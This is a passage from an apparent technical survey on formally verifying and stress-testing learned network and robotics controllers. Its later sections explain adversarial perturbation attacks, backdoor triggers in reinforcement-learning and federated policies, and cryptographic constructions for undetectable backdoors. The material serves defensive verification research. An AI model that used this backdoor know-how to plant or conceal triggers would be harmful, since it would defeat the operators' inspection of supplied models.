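Aurora's model has no useful invariant of this kind. It allows every observation as a start, so φ would have to be true of all of them, including the bad ones. The "invariants" that whiRL 2.0 finds for Aurora are limits on single decisions, which it locates by binary search. One is a limit on how far the output can fall below zero on an excellent link, and the other is the level of loss above which the policy always slows down.

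Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. The second limit revealed differences between the copies that engineers would have missed by comparing rewards alone. Some failed to slow down only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. Others failed when the ratios passed a fixed value.

The tool can also let chosen inputs take any value. If a property still holds, this proves that those inputs don't affect it. With five identical jobs waiting, DeepRM always preferred starting job 2 to waiting, no matter which resources were free. So this network generally fails to wait when the cluster is full, not only when the display values are unusual. The DeepRM network that Kazak and colleagues checked could leave half a cluster idle, so the two teams probably checked networks from different training runs.

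### Controllers of physical machines

A car or a drone obeys equations that engineers know fairly well. If f gives the next state for a state x and an action u, and π is the policy, the next state is

g(x) = f(x, π(x))

Li and colleagues show how α,β-CROWN can bound this combined function just as it bounds a network. In reachability analysis, the tool computes a box that contains every possible next state, uses that box as the new starting range, and repeats. The run is safe for as long as no box contains a bad state.

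The boxes tend to grow too large. For example, suppose a position x changes by x′ = x + u, with the rule u = −x/2. If x starts between −1 and 1, its true range after one step is −1/2 to 1/2, but adding the separate ranges of x and u gives −1.5 to 1.5. After five steps, the true range is about ±0.03 and the computed range is about ±7.6. Linear bounds avoid the error in this example by keeping the connection between x and u, but some error returns whenever a function is nonlinear.

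Lyapunov functions avoid following the run at all. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step:

V(g(x)) < V(x) for all x other than the target

In the example, V(x) = x² works, since each step cuts it to a quarter. The inequality concerns one step, so a verifier can check it over a region. If no run can leave that region, every run in it approaches the target. In practice the check allows a small tolerance near the target, where the two sides of the inequality are almost equal. Li and colleagues also allow f to be a neural network trained on data, but the proof is then about the learned model, and it holds for the machine only if that model is accurate.

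A barrier certificate is an invariant written as a function. It is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every bad state, and can't go from zero or negative to positive in one step. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) combines barrier certificates with Lyapunov functions for a simulated spacecraft that must dock without entering forbidden states. A program trains a second network to act as the certificate, a verifier searches for states that break the certificate's conditions, and the program adds those states to the training data. This repeats until the verifier finds none. For large regions, the method links several simpler certificates in sequence.

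### A proof for a trip of any length

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) treats the physics separately from the network. In one of its examples, a network sets the acceleration of a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. If the closing speed is v and the strongest braking is B, the follower needs a gap of at least v²/(2B) to avoid a crash. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres.

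Their method, VerSAILLE, works as follows:

1. Describe a range of permitted accelerations for every state. Full braking is always permitted, and anything else only if enough room will remain at the next decision.
2. Prove with a theorem prover that any controller that stays within these limits never crashes. The invariant is that the follower can still stop in time.
3. Ask a neural network verifier whether the network ever chooses a forbidden acceleration in a state where the invariant holds.

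If the answer is no, the car is safe for a trip of any length, even though the verifier checks only single decisions. The term v² is not linear, so Teuber and colleagues also built a tool that splits such queries into linear ones and filters out false alarms. With it, they found that the larger of their two networks acted unsafely on about 3 percent of inputs. After further training, the network passed the check everywhere except at very small gaps, where a backup controller can brake.

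In a comparison with four programs that follow the run step by step, the new tool covered all the states, for unlimited time, in 70 seconds. The best of the four took 711 seconds to show safety for a tenth of a second of driving on 0.009 percent of the states. Those four programs were designed for limited periods, so the comparison reflects the difference in method more than their quality. The new tool's guarantee assumes that the leading car keeps a constant speed, so it no longer applies if that car brakes.

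Later work covers imperfect sensors and larger machines. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) check an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. They assume that the error in the estimated position never exceeds a fixed limit, and compute the starting states from which the worst errors could cause a failure within a set time. For a neural network controller, a verifier first bounds the actions the controller could take given those errors. The result is reliable only if the actual error stays within the assumed limit.

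In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train the controller and its certificate together. The certificate shows that two nearby flights of a drone draw closer exponentially, according to a learned measure of distance. For a drone model with ten state variables, training took under ten minutes. A mathematical shortcut reduced the number of matrices to check from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024. The guarantee holds only while the flights remain in the certified region, and the certificate does not show that they will.

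### Why Internet traffic is harder to model

Aurora has no equation like the one for stopping distance. *Contracts* points out that congestion controllers can't directly observe link capacities or competing flows. Other senders also react to what Aurora does. If Aurora slows down, a competitor may speed up and take the freed capacity, so Aurora's next measurements depend on which algorithm that competitor runs.

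Even a path with one sender behaves oddly. Arun's *"Solving" Congestion Control* gives the example of Wi-Fi equipment that waits to group small packets before sending them. More traffic fills a group sooner, so measured delay can fall as the load rises. Operating systems and mobile networks also add delays. Nobody knows the probabilities of all these effects, and they differ from path to path.

A nondeterministic model needs no probabilities because it specifies only what can happen. In the simplest version of Arun's model, packets enter a queue of limited size, leave at a fixed rate, and then take a fixed time to travel. An adversary may delay any packet by up to D more seconds but may not reorder packets. A proof that holds against this adversary covers every combination of Wi-Fi packet grouping, scheduling delays and similar effects that adds no more than D seconds of delay.

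*Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) builds a fuller version into a tool called CCAC and applies it to hand-written algorithms, including Copa, which two of the researchers had designed. CCAC proved that Copa always uses at least half of a link when a single component on the path adds irregular delay. With several such components, it found a case where Copa's throughput falls almost to zero, which the designers had not foreseen. It also found delays that stop BBR from detecting free capacity. Facebook adopted the fix that the researchers proposed.

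CCAC itself covers only runs of fewer than 20 time steps. To cover unlimited time on a link of fixed capacity, Arun and colleagues guessed a range of queue lengths and sending windows for Copa. They then used CCAC to show that Copa moves into this range from outside and never leaves it. The range is an invariant, and it can be useful in this model because the sender's action affects the queue.

The model restricts how capacity can change, because if it could change arbitrarily from moment to moment, no algorithm would perform well and there would be nothing worth proving. The model also leaves out reordered packets and some real paths on which packets are lost whatever the sender does, such as a bursty link followed by a very small buffer. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) notes that strong assumptions like these are common in formal work on congestion control.

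The largest omission is competing traffic. Modelling two flows on one link requires equations that multiply unknowns together, which CCAC's solver could not handle. Conventional mathematical proof can still answer some of these questions. Arun reports a proof that every algorithm designed to limit delay at the time could starve one of two competing senders on common kinds of network path.

A model like CCAC's could replace Aurora's permissive transition relation and would produce fewer spurious counterexamples, because it would rule out the sender that keeps slowing down and still loses half its packets to congestion. It would also make each query larger. The state would have to include the queue and the sending rate as well as the ten intervals of history, and the query would have to encode the sending ratio, which divides one unknown by another. With two Aurora senders, every step would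 need two copies of the neural network. In *Towards provably performant congestion control*, Agarwal, Arun and colleagues instead work out what information a controller needs to perform provably well, and design the algorithm around it.

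## Testing for failures that proofs do not reach

A proof needs a query that the solver can finish, and a proof about a sequence of decisions also needs a model of how the environment responds. Some requirements concern averages, which a property of the form "for every input" cannot express. For example, a video service may want viewers to spend less than 0.2 percent of their time looking at a frozen picture. Where these limits rule out a proof, engineers have to run the policy and look at the results. They have to decide which conditions to test and how much confidence to place in a test that finds no failures.

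### What coverage can measure

Statement coverage doesn't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because any single test runs every line of its code. Pei and colleagues instead proposed neuron coverage, the percentage of neurons that at least one test activates. Their tool, DeepXplore, uses the network's gradients to change an input until an inactive neuron activates. It keeps the change realistic, for instance by brightening a whole photograph evenly.

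In the toy network from the first section, tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a failure. The input (0, 0) switches on all four neurons, so one test gives 100 percent coverage. The output there is −3, which satisfies the requirement "always below 4", but the requirement fails at (−0.3, −0.5), where two of the neurons are off. Counting which combinations of neurons are on would distinguish the two inputs, but even Aurora has far too many possible combinations to test.

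For a controller, measuring coverage over conditions is more useful. An engineer can divide capacity, delay, loss and buffer size into five bands each and record which of the 625 combinations the tests included. This exposes obvious gaps but misses failures that depend on how conditions change from one second to the next.

### Searching for bad conditions

Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, automated the search for such sequences. They used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to create network conditions in which the protocol under test performs badly. They tried this on video streaming and congestion control. The adversary changes only how the link behaves, and does not falsify measurements or single out packets as a deliberate attacker might.

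The adversary must look for conditions in which good performance was possible. Otherwise it could simply cut the link, and every sender does badly on a dead link. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, build this into the score that their search maximises. For a measure where higher is better, such as throughput, it is:

score = (reference − target) / max(reference, target)

The target is the algorithm under test, and the reference is either another algorithm on the same link or a calculated limit. If the reference achieves 40 megabits per second and the target achieves 10, the score is 0.75. Every algorithm scores somewhat badly against a calculated limit because no sender can use new capacity the instant it appears, whereas another algorithm's result is known to be achievable.

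Each AdvNet test is a trace, a list of intervals of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, each with its own bandwidth and latency. A genetic algorithm keeps the traces with the highest scores, swaps segments between them, changes some numbers at random and runs the results. With an hour of computing time for each method, the algorithm scored 23 percent higher on average than random generation.

Real protocol code gives slightly different results on each run, so the highest score among hundreds of traces is partly due to luck. Ahmed and colleagues found that the top-scoring trace usually scored much lower when they ran it again. AdvNet therefore spends the last tenth of its time re-running the best 25 traces and discarding the weaker ones. For the same reason, an engineer who finds a failure by search should reproduce it several times before reporting it.

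Ahmed and colleagues used AdvNet to test 17 human-written congestion-control algorithms in the Linux kernel, comparing each with every other as a reference under two performance goals. AdvNet found conditions that favoured the reference in 448 of the 544 cases. In one trace for BBR, the delay stayed high for about a second and then dropped, so later packets overtook earlier ones. The reordering exposed a kernel bug in which the receiver failed to update its acknowledgements, and BBR stopped sending until a timer expired. The formal model that Arun and colleagues used for BBR leaves out reordered packets, so it could not have revealed this bug.

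### Measuring avoidable failure

The choice of reference matters. When throughput and delay counted equally, only 6 of the 16 possible references exposed a large weakness in BBR. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, compare a learned policy with the best of several references on each trace. They call the difference regret. If J(π, e) is the total reward of policy π on trace e, and Π is the set of references, then:

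regret(e) = (highest J(π′, e) for any π′ in Π) − J(π, e)

The tool REGUARD searches for the trace with the highest regret, meaning the one where a policy falls furthest short of the achievable performance. It found conditions in which the video bitrate controller Pensieve, the congestion controller Sage and the load balancer Park lost 43 to 64 percent of that performance. On one fast link with intermittent packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94 percent lower than BBR's.

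Park assigns jobs to ten servers of different speeds, and its failure is easy to recognise as a fault. It sent 5.6 percent of jobs to one slow server on ordinary workloads, but 76.3 percent on the workloads that REGUARD found, which consist mostly of small jobs. At least one fast server was idle in 98 percent of the steps.

Hè and colleagues describe the result as a certified lower bound on the worst case. This claim is correct but modest, since any trace on which a policy loses half its performance proves that the worst case is at least that bad. How much worse it could be depends on how good the references are and on how close the search came to the most damaging trace, which nobody can measure for a search of this kind.

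On Pensieve, Hè and colleagues found far larger gaps with random search than with the method of Gilad and colleagues, but the order was reversed on Park. A search that finds nothing may therefore have been the wrong kind for that policy, so it makes sense to run at least two different kinds.

### Learned and hand-written controllers under the same adversary

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked in *CCLab* whether learned congestion controllers are more fragile than hand-written ones. They compared two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, with the hand-written Cubic, Vegas, Illinois and LP. In Orca, a neural network periodically adjusts a conventional algorithm. Canopy builds on Orca and uses formal verification during training.

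CCLab trains a separate adversary for each controller. At each step, the adversary observes the state of the connection and sets the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second. Its reward is the negative of the link's utilisation, minus a penalty when packets wait in the queue for less time than they do on random traces. Without that penalty, the adversary could reduce utilisation just by pushing the controller towards shorter queues, which is a trade-off and not necessarily a fault.

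A smoothness limit, meant to keep the traces plausible, caps the average change in bandwidth between steps at 48 megabits per second. This limit is loose, because two numbers drawn at random between 1 and 96 differ by only about 32 on average. The traces can still be much rougher than most real links.

Chen and colleagues then ran every controller on the worst trace found for each of the six:

| Controller | Kind | Utilisation on random traces | Utilisation on its worst trace | Drop in percentage points |
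|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 |
| Orca | Learned | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12.1 |
| Vegas | Hand-written | 65.2% | 48.4% | 16.7 |
| Illinois | Hand-written | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18.4 |
| Cubic | Hand-written | 94.5% | 75.7% | 18.8 |
| LP | Hand-written | 85.6% | 56.0% | 29.6 |

The learned controllers lost the least. Chen and colleagues attribute this to faster reactions, since Orca's and Canopy's limits on unacknowledged data changed far more from step to step than those of the other four. In a separate test, they imitated bad measurements by adding errors of up to 50 percent, in either direction, to the minimum round-trip time that controllers rely on. Utilisation fell by about 3 points for Canopy and 8 for Orca, compared with 11 for Vegas and 15 for BBR.

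The ranking considers only utilisation. On the trace built for Orca, packets queued for an average of 62 milliseconds under Orca and 69 under Canopy, but only 26 under Vegas. LP did poorly partly because it is designed to carry background traffic and give way at the first sign of a queue. On one trace, repeated rises and falls in bandwidth slowly built up a queue until LP cut its rate sharply, and bandwidth rose again before LP had recovered. Orca used 93 percent of the available bandwidth on the same trace.

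These results do not necessarily conflict with Sage's collapse. CCLab's adversary varied only the bandwidth, while Sage failed on a link that lost packets for reasons other than congestion. CCLab also did not test Sage. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that two learned controllers coped well with changing bandwidth in an emulator.

For four of the six controllers, the most damaging trace was one built for a different controller. The adversary built for each of those four had missed a worse trace, which confirms that such searches stop short of the worst case. Teams can keep every bad trace they find and run it on each new policy, an extra test that takes little effort. They might also use the traces in retraining.

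### What a clean test record proves

Adversarial search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it will occur. Estimating that rate requires testing the policy under conditions sampled at random from those in which it will operate.

Suppose each run fails with probability p. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still consistent with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

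(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A test of 300 runs without a failure shows that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If one of n runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

A controller that decides ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day. Even if only one in a million is bad, each controller makes a bad decision about every 28 hours, and a thousand controllers together make about 860 a day. Whether this matters depends on what a bad decision does. Choosing a slightly low bitrate for one chunk is harmless, but dropping a sender to its minimum rate may leave it stuck there.

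The runs must also be independent. One controller makes three million decisions in three and a half days, but a thousand consecutive decisions on a quiet link are closer to one test than to a thousand. If each independent run lasts a minute, three million runs take 5.7 years on one machine, or about two days on a thousand machines.

Traces from an adversarial search don't count towards n, because the search did not draw them at random. The count also restarts at zero after retraining, since the new policy may fail where the old one did not.

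### From the emulator to real viewers

A thousand machines can complete millions of emulated runs, but the 3/n limit then applies only to the emulator. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) measured how far emulated results can diverge from real ones. They built Puffer, a free website that streams live television, and randomly assigned each viewing session to one of several algorithms without telling the viewer which.

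In emulation, Pensieve had the fewest stalls. With real viewers, it stalled for 0.17 percent of viewing time, compared with 0.19 percent for a simple rule based on how full the buffer is. That difference was within the margin of error, and Pensieve's picture quality was measurably worse. On slow connections, Pensieve stalled less than the simple rule, but again with a considerable loss of quality.

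The comparison was not entirely even because Pensieve optimized for a high bitrate, while the other algorithms optimized for good picture quality. Yan and colleagues could not change Pensieve's goal, but they followed its designers' advice, trained six versions and chose the best.

Stronger evidence comes from Fugu, the researchers' own algorithm, in which a neural network predicts how long each chunk will take to arrive and a conventional planner chooses the quality. Fugu, trained on data from Puffer's viewers, had the best picture quality of the five algorithms and stalled for 0.12 percent of the time. When the researchers changed only the source of the training data, using the emulator instead, the same design performed worse with real viewers than every other algorithm.

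Improvements in stalling are hard to measure in field trials because stalls are rare. Only 3 percent of the streams had any. Even with 1.75 years of video per algorithm, the margin of error on the share of time stalled was between 10 and 17 percent of the measured share. With one year of video per algorithm, Yan and colleagues could not have distinguished a 20 percent improvement from chance. Facebook's trial of a policy similar to Pensieve had 30 million streams, but the 0.4 percent fall in stalls it reported was within statistical noise and is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

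Margins of error usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data. At that rate, a margin of 5 percent would take roughly 7 to 20 years of video for each algorithm. The trial continued to grow, and the final 2020 version of the paper covers 38.6 years of video and 63,508 users. Yan and colleagues still found that learned algorithms struggled to beat the simple rule. Yan writes in a later thesis that Puffer had streamed 60 years of video to 120,000 users by June 2020.

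An emulator can run two algorithms on exactly the same trace, which removes much of the random variation and makes small differences visible. It is therefore better for catching small regressions between versions than a staged rollout, which starts with a few users, but it is a poor way to decide which algorithm will serve real users best. A staged rollout can reveal large failures early but will rarely show whether a difference of a few percent is real.

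### Choosing policies by agreement

Field data covers only conditions that have already occurred. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) use a verifier to predict which policies will cope with conditions outside their training. They assume that when policies are trained separately on the same task, the good ones make similar decisions, while the bad ones make different mistakes and so disagree.

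For two policies N₁ and N₂ and a range of inputs Ψ, they define disagreement as the largest difference between the outputs:

D(N₁, N₂) = max |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| over all x in Ψ

The method has four steps:

1. Train several policies that differ only in their random starting point, and keep those that earn a high reward in training.
2. For each pair, ask the verifier whether any input in Ψ makes the outputs differ by at least α. Raise or lower α until the largest difference is known closely enough.
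3. Give each policy a score equal to its average disagreement with the others.
4. Remove the quarter with the highest scores, recalculate, and repeat until the remaining scores are similar.

Sixteen policies make 120 pairs, and each pair needs several queries. However, the engineer only has to supply the range of inputs, and does not need to specify the correct action or model the new environment.

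Amir and colleagues tried this with 16 versions of Aurora that had all done well in training, where the initial sending rate was at most 1.5 times the link's capacity. In the new conditions, the initial rate could be up to eight times the capacity, and the link had a shallow buffer, so losses could be extreme. Nine of the 16 versions failed to cope in simulation. The method removed all nine and ended with the version that performed best. On Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it reduced 16 policies to three. All three coped with a longer track, but the method also discarded two others that did.

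Searching with gradients did worse than searching with a verifier. It often missed the inputs on which two policies differed most, so it underestimated their disagreement, and in most cases it selected policies that generalised poorly.

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the policies share. Sixteen copies of Aurora trained in its original simulator, which had no packet-processing noise, might agree closely and all fail on links with very low latency. Training some of the copies in a different simulator or with a different reward would make their agreement stronger evidence that they are correct.

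## Checking against attackers

A low failure rate in random tests is weak evidence that a policy is secure, because attackers can search for the rare failures and cause them on purpose. A security check therefore starts by defining what a particular attacker can change.

### Who can change what

| Attacker | Observations | Environment | Training data | Weights | What a check must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
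| Outsider on the network path, such as a router | Indirectly, by delaying or dropping packets | Yes | Only if the operator trains on live traffic | No | Every mix of delay and loss within a stated limit |
| Competing user | Indirectly, through their own traffic | Partly, by using shared capacity | Only if the operator trains on live traffic | No | Sequences of ordinary traffic |
| Data supplier | No | No | Yes | Only through training | Triggers learned from the data |
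| Model supplier | Only with access to the running system | No | Yes | Yes | Hidden behaviour on rare inputs |
| Insider | Directly | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Any value the insider can write |

A supplier can become an insider in Open RAN, a mobile network design in which an operator buys equipment and control programs from different companies. The programs, called xApps, share a database of radio measurements. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) that an xApp given write access to this database when it only needs to read can change what other xApps observe. Signature checks won't stop an xApp whose own supplier put the harmful code in it. The attacker in *Rogue Cell* (2025) is an untrusted radio cell that misleads the program steering phones between cells.

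A model supplier who has planted a backdoor still needs a way to deliver the trigger once the policy is running. Sending some traffic through the network may be enough, so engineers should also consider attackers who fit two rows of the table.

### Turning an attacker's budget into a property

Zangooei and colleagues include a robustness property partly because an attacker could slightly alter an observation to get someone a disproportionate share of a resource, as in their CMARS counterexample. To check for such attacks, an engineer can use their formula, |π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d, where x is the unaltered observation and s is the attacker's change. The lower and upper limits on each part of s have to match what the attacker can change. Both limits are zero for an input the attacker can't touch, while the limits for an input an insider can overwrite have to allow every value the insider could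 write.

A proof of this property means that no attacker within the budget can move a single decision by more than d. It holds even if the attacker knows every weight and, unlike a test with simulated attacks, it covers attack methods that nobody has thought of yet.

However, the proof doesn't limit the effect of many small changes in a row. Suppose d is 0.1 for Aurora, and the policy would hold its rate steady without an attack. An attacker who lowers every output by 0.1 divides the rate by 1.0025 at each decision. After 1,000 decisions, or 50 seconds at 20 decisions a second, the rate has fallen to about a twelfth. The policy might raise its rate again as the link empties, but a proof about one decision doesn't show that it would.

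Engineers also need to compare the damage an attacker can do to a learned controller with the damage the same attacker could do to any controller. A router that drops every packet stops both BBR and Aurora. Engineers need to rule out attacks that do a lot of damage with little interference. Sage collapsed on a fast link with intermittent packet loss, which suggests that a router could slow some learned senders badly by dropping relatively few packets.

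### Why a norm bound can mislead

Robustness checks usually limit the attacker with a norm bound, which lets every input change by up to ε in either direction. A router can't change Aurora's inputs that freely. It can delay or drop packets, and Aurora then computes its inputs from the packets that arrive.

Let m be the true lowest average delay on the path, D the longest delay the router can add, and p the largest share of packets it can drop. If the honest latency ratio is r and the honest sending ratio is q, the values Aurora sees, r′ and q′, obey:

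r·m/(m + D) ≤ r′ ≤ r + D/m
q ≤ q′ ≤ q/(1 − p)

A router that adds 5 milliseconds of delay can raise the latency ratio by 0.1 on a path whose minimum delay is 50 milliseconds, and by 2.5 on a path whose minimum delay is 2 milliseconds. A robustness proof with ε = 0.1 therefore covers this router on the first path, but on the second it covers only a router that adds at most 0.2 milliseconds.

The lower limit on r′ makes sense because a router can't make packets arrive early, but it can delay them from the start of the connection and remove that delay later. Suppose the true minimum delay is 50 milliseconds and the router adds another 50, so Aurora records 100 as the lowest delay. If a queue later raises the true delay to 100 and the router removes its added delay as the queue grows, Aurora still measures 100. It then computes a ratio of 1.0 instead of the true 2.0. The latency gradient also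 stays near zero, so neither delay measure shows the congestion.

In other ways a norm bound gives the attacker too much power. It lets all 30 inputs move independently, although the gradient and the ratio come from the same packets. It also lets the attacker rewrite all ten intervals at every decision, even though nine of them are already in Aurora's memory. An attacker on the network will therefore be unable to produce some of the counterexamples.

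The attacker also can't see the observation, which exists only inside the sender. *Good Learning, Bad Performance* describes an attack on learned congestion control in which the attacker first estimates the sender's inputs and then chooses how to interfere. A check should therefore still cover such attacks, even though the missing information makes them harder.

Once m, D and p are fixed, the limits above are linear, and any of the solvers described can use them. An engineer can repeat the query for several values of m to cover short and long paths.

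### Measured attacks

Chen and colleagues measured what happens when an adversary alters the minimum round-trip time that a sender relies on. When the adversary could change it by up to 5 percent, BBR's utilisation fell by 4.5 percentage points, while Orca, Canopy and Vegas each lost less than one point. They warn that this tests sensitivity and is a poor model of a real attacker, who would have to break into the measuring software. A router could produce part of the effect by adding constant delay, which can raise the minimum but not lower it.

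Gajjar and colleagues attacked two Open RAN programs on more realistic equipment. One detects radio interference. The attacker watches its inputs and outputs, trains a copy, and uses the copy to find input changes that will fool the original. Computing a change for each new input took 1.4 seconds with one copy and 4 seconds with another, which is too slow because the program must act in under a second. So they computed in advance a single change that works on many inputs, called a universal perturbation. With a large enough change, the detector's accuracy fell to 37 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On their test network, the detector then failed to report a jammer, and the network kept a fixed transmission setting that lowered throughput and raised the error rate.

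The second program saves power by switching off radio cells when few people are using them. In an emulator, the attack made it switch off two of six extra-capacity cells at a busy time, and throughput dropped suddenly. Both programs were classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) used four known methods to plant a backdoor trigger in a small radio controller trained by reinforcement learning, with 160 inputs and two actions, one normal and one harmful. In most cases the trigger cut the controller's total score from about 0.17 to about −4.7. Nearly all of that drop comes from a fixed penalty that the researchers subtract whenever the controller picks the harmful action. Without the penalty, the score under attack was −0.16. The experiment shows that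 a trigger can take control of a policy, but it gives little evidence of how much phone users would suffer.

The best figures for video come from an older paper, Zhang and Huang's *Adversarial Attacks on Federated-Learned Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms* (2024). They studied federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and combine the results. A malicious participant planted a backdoor aimed at a single client. The backdoor doubled that client's penalty for frozen video in one case and raised it fivefold in another. It had little effect on other clients, so an average over all viewers would barely show the attack.

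### Competing users who send ordinary traffic

A competing user can slow a victim down using only legitimate packets, while the victim's measurements all remain accurate. The attacker sends a burst, waits for the victim to slow down, stops, and sends another burst just as the victim recovers. They could train a policy to do this, with a reward that rises when the victim's throughput falls.

The robustness property doesn't cover this because there is no false observation to compare with an accurate one. The other single-policy properties may not cover it either. Aurora's property 3 applies only when at least half the packets are lost in all ten intervals, so if a competitor causes heavy loss in only nine of them, the proof doesn't apply. The harm also comes from the order of events, since each of the victim's decisions may be reasonable given what it has just measured, even though the whole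 sequence leaves it with a small share of the link.

A useful property would limit how much damage a competitor can do for a given amount of traffic. If C is the link's capacity and c is the competitor's average rate, an engineer could require:

victim's average throughput ≥ β·(C − c)

With β = 0.5, a competitor who uses 10 percent of the link can't push the victim below 45 percent. Proving this requires modelling the shared queue and many decisions in a row. Modelling two flows was already too hard for CCAC's solver, so for now most engineers will have to search for violations instead.

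Chen and colleagues' bandwidth traces are a partial substitute. They treat competing traffic as one possible cause of changing bandwidth and do not assume a deliberate attacker. Their adversary sets the bandwidth directly, without having to send any traffic. To cut a link from 96 megabits per second to 1, a real competitor would have to send about 95 megabits per second, and the victim's own packets would compete for the space. The adversary is therefore stronger than most competitors in this respect, so its traces need to be replayed with real competing traffic before anyone treats them as practical attacks.

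### Checking for a planted trigger

A backdoor needs a trigger that works on many different inputs. Sun, Usman and colleagues, in *VPN*, turned this into a property that a verifier can check. Their networks classify images, and a trigger is a small patch of pixels with fixed values. If T is a finite set of test images that the network f classifies correctly, the network is poisoned when some patch p and some label t satisfy:

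f(p(x)) = t for every x in T

The VPN algorithm allows a trigger to fail on up to a chosen number of images, k, since an attack can succeed without working every time. It takes one image, one patch position and one label, and uses a solver to find pixel values for the patch that produce that label. It then tries the same values on the other images. If they fail on too many, it rules out those exact values and runs the solver again. Once k + 1 images have yielded no trigger, the algorithm reports that the network is free of poisoning.

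That result covers only the images in T and patches up to the chosen size. The published algorithm also treats a solver timeout on a patch as proof that no values exist, so a few timeouts could lead it to declare a poisoned network clean. Counting timeouts as "unknown" would avoid this error.

Sun and colleagues tested VPN on networks that they had poisoned themselves. On two small networks for handwritten digits, the triggers it found made the networks assign the attacker's label to 86 to 97 percent of images. On two larger networks trained on the same poisoned data, the same triggers worked for 40 to 81 percent of images. For traffic signs, the solver took 5,108 seconds to find a trigger, which worked on just over 30 percent of images.

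An engineer could adapt the idea to a policy by using recorded observations as T and checking whether a single change s, within the attacker's budget, makes the policy act harmfully on all of them. Because T is finite, one query can cover all of it, using one copy of the network per observation. Sixteen observations would take 16 copies of Aurora, or 768 neurons. The check is most useful where a robustness proof has failed, because a completed proof already rules out any trigger in the same range that moves the action by more than d.

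A positive result doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Like a backdoor trigger, Gajjar and colleagues' universal perturbation is a single change that works on many inputs, but it exploited ordinary weaknesses in a network trained without tampering. The operator's remedy is the same in both cases, since an attacker can use either a planted backdoor or an ordinary weakness.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

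Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors, provided that some standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In their definition, a malicious trainer produces a network h̃ together with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that flips the network's output. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A gives almost the same results on h̃ as on an honestly trained network h:

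|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible in n

The number n is the security parameter, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. The paper contains three constructions:

| Network | What the inspector may use | Assumption |
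|---|---|---|
| Any model | Queries to the model only | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| One hidden layer of cosine neurons with random weights, and a trained output layer | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| One hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random weights, averaged and compared with a threshold | All weights and training data | Finding a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph, is hard |

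The first construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check. The network reads part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker chooses the output, and otherwise the network behaves normally. An inspector who has the weights may notice the part that checks signatures, but would still have to forge a signature to find an input that makes the network produce the attacker's output.

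In the other two constructions, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random weights. In the ReLU version, the weights vary slightly more along one secret direction, which involves only a few input coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the neurons' average output above the threshold.

### What the theorem means for supplied weights

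An operator who buys a policy and finds nothing wrong with it can't conclude that it is clean. This applies to verifiers too. A sound verifier can't prove a backdoored network robust, because that network does have bad inputs. If it could quickly prove honest networks of the same kind robust, it could tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. For the second and third constructions, an efficient verifier must therefore fail on nearly all honest networks too, and the operator would see "unknown" in both cases.

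However, the two stronger results, in which a backdoor stays hidden even from someone who reads the network's weights, apply only to networks with a hidden layer that stays random. They don't cover Aurora, Pensieve or DeepRM, because reinforcement learning adjusts every layer of those networks. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

The guarantee is also for large n, and the input must be longer than n. Aurora's input is only 30 numbers. In the ReLU construction, the secret direction involves fewer than √30 of them, so at most five. There are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs out of 30, and a computer can try them all. The theorem relies on this search being infeasible, which it isn't for Aurora, although it may still miss a faint pattern if the network has few neurons. With the 160 inputs of Uddin and colleagues' controller, the direction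 could involve 12 inputs, which can be chosen in about 4 × 10¹⁷ ways. Aurora's 48 neurons are almost certainly too few to check a digital signature, and an operator could easily notice thousands of extra ones.

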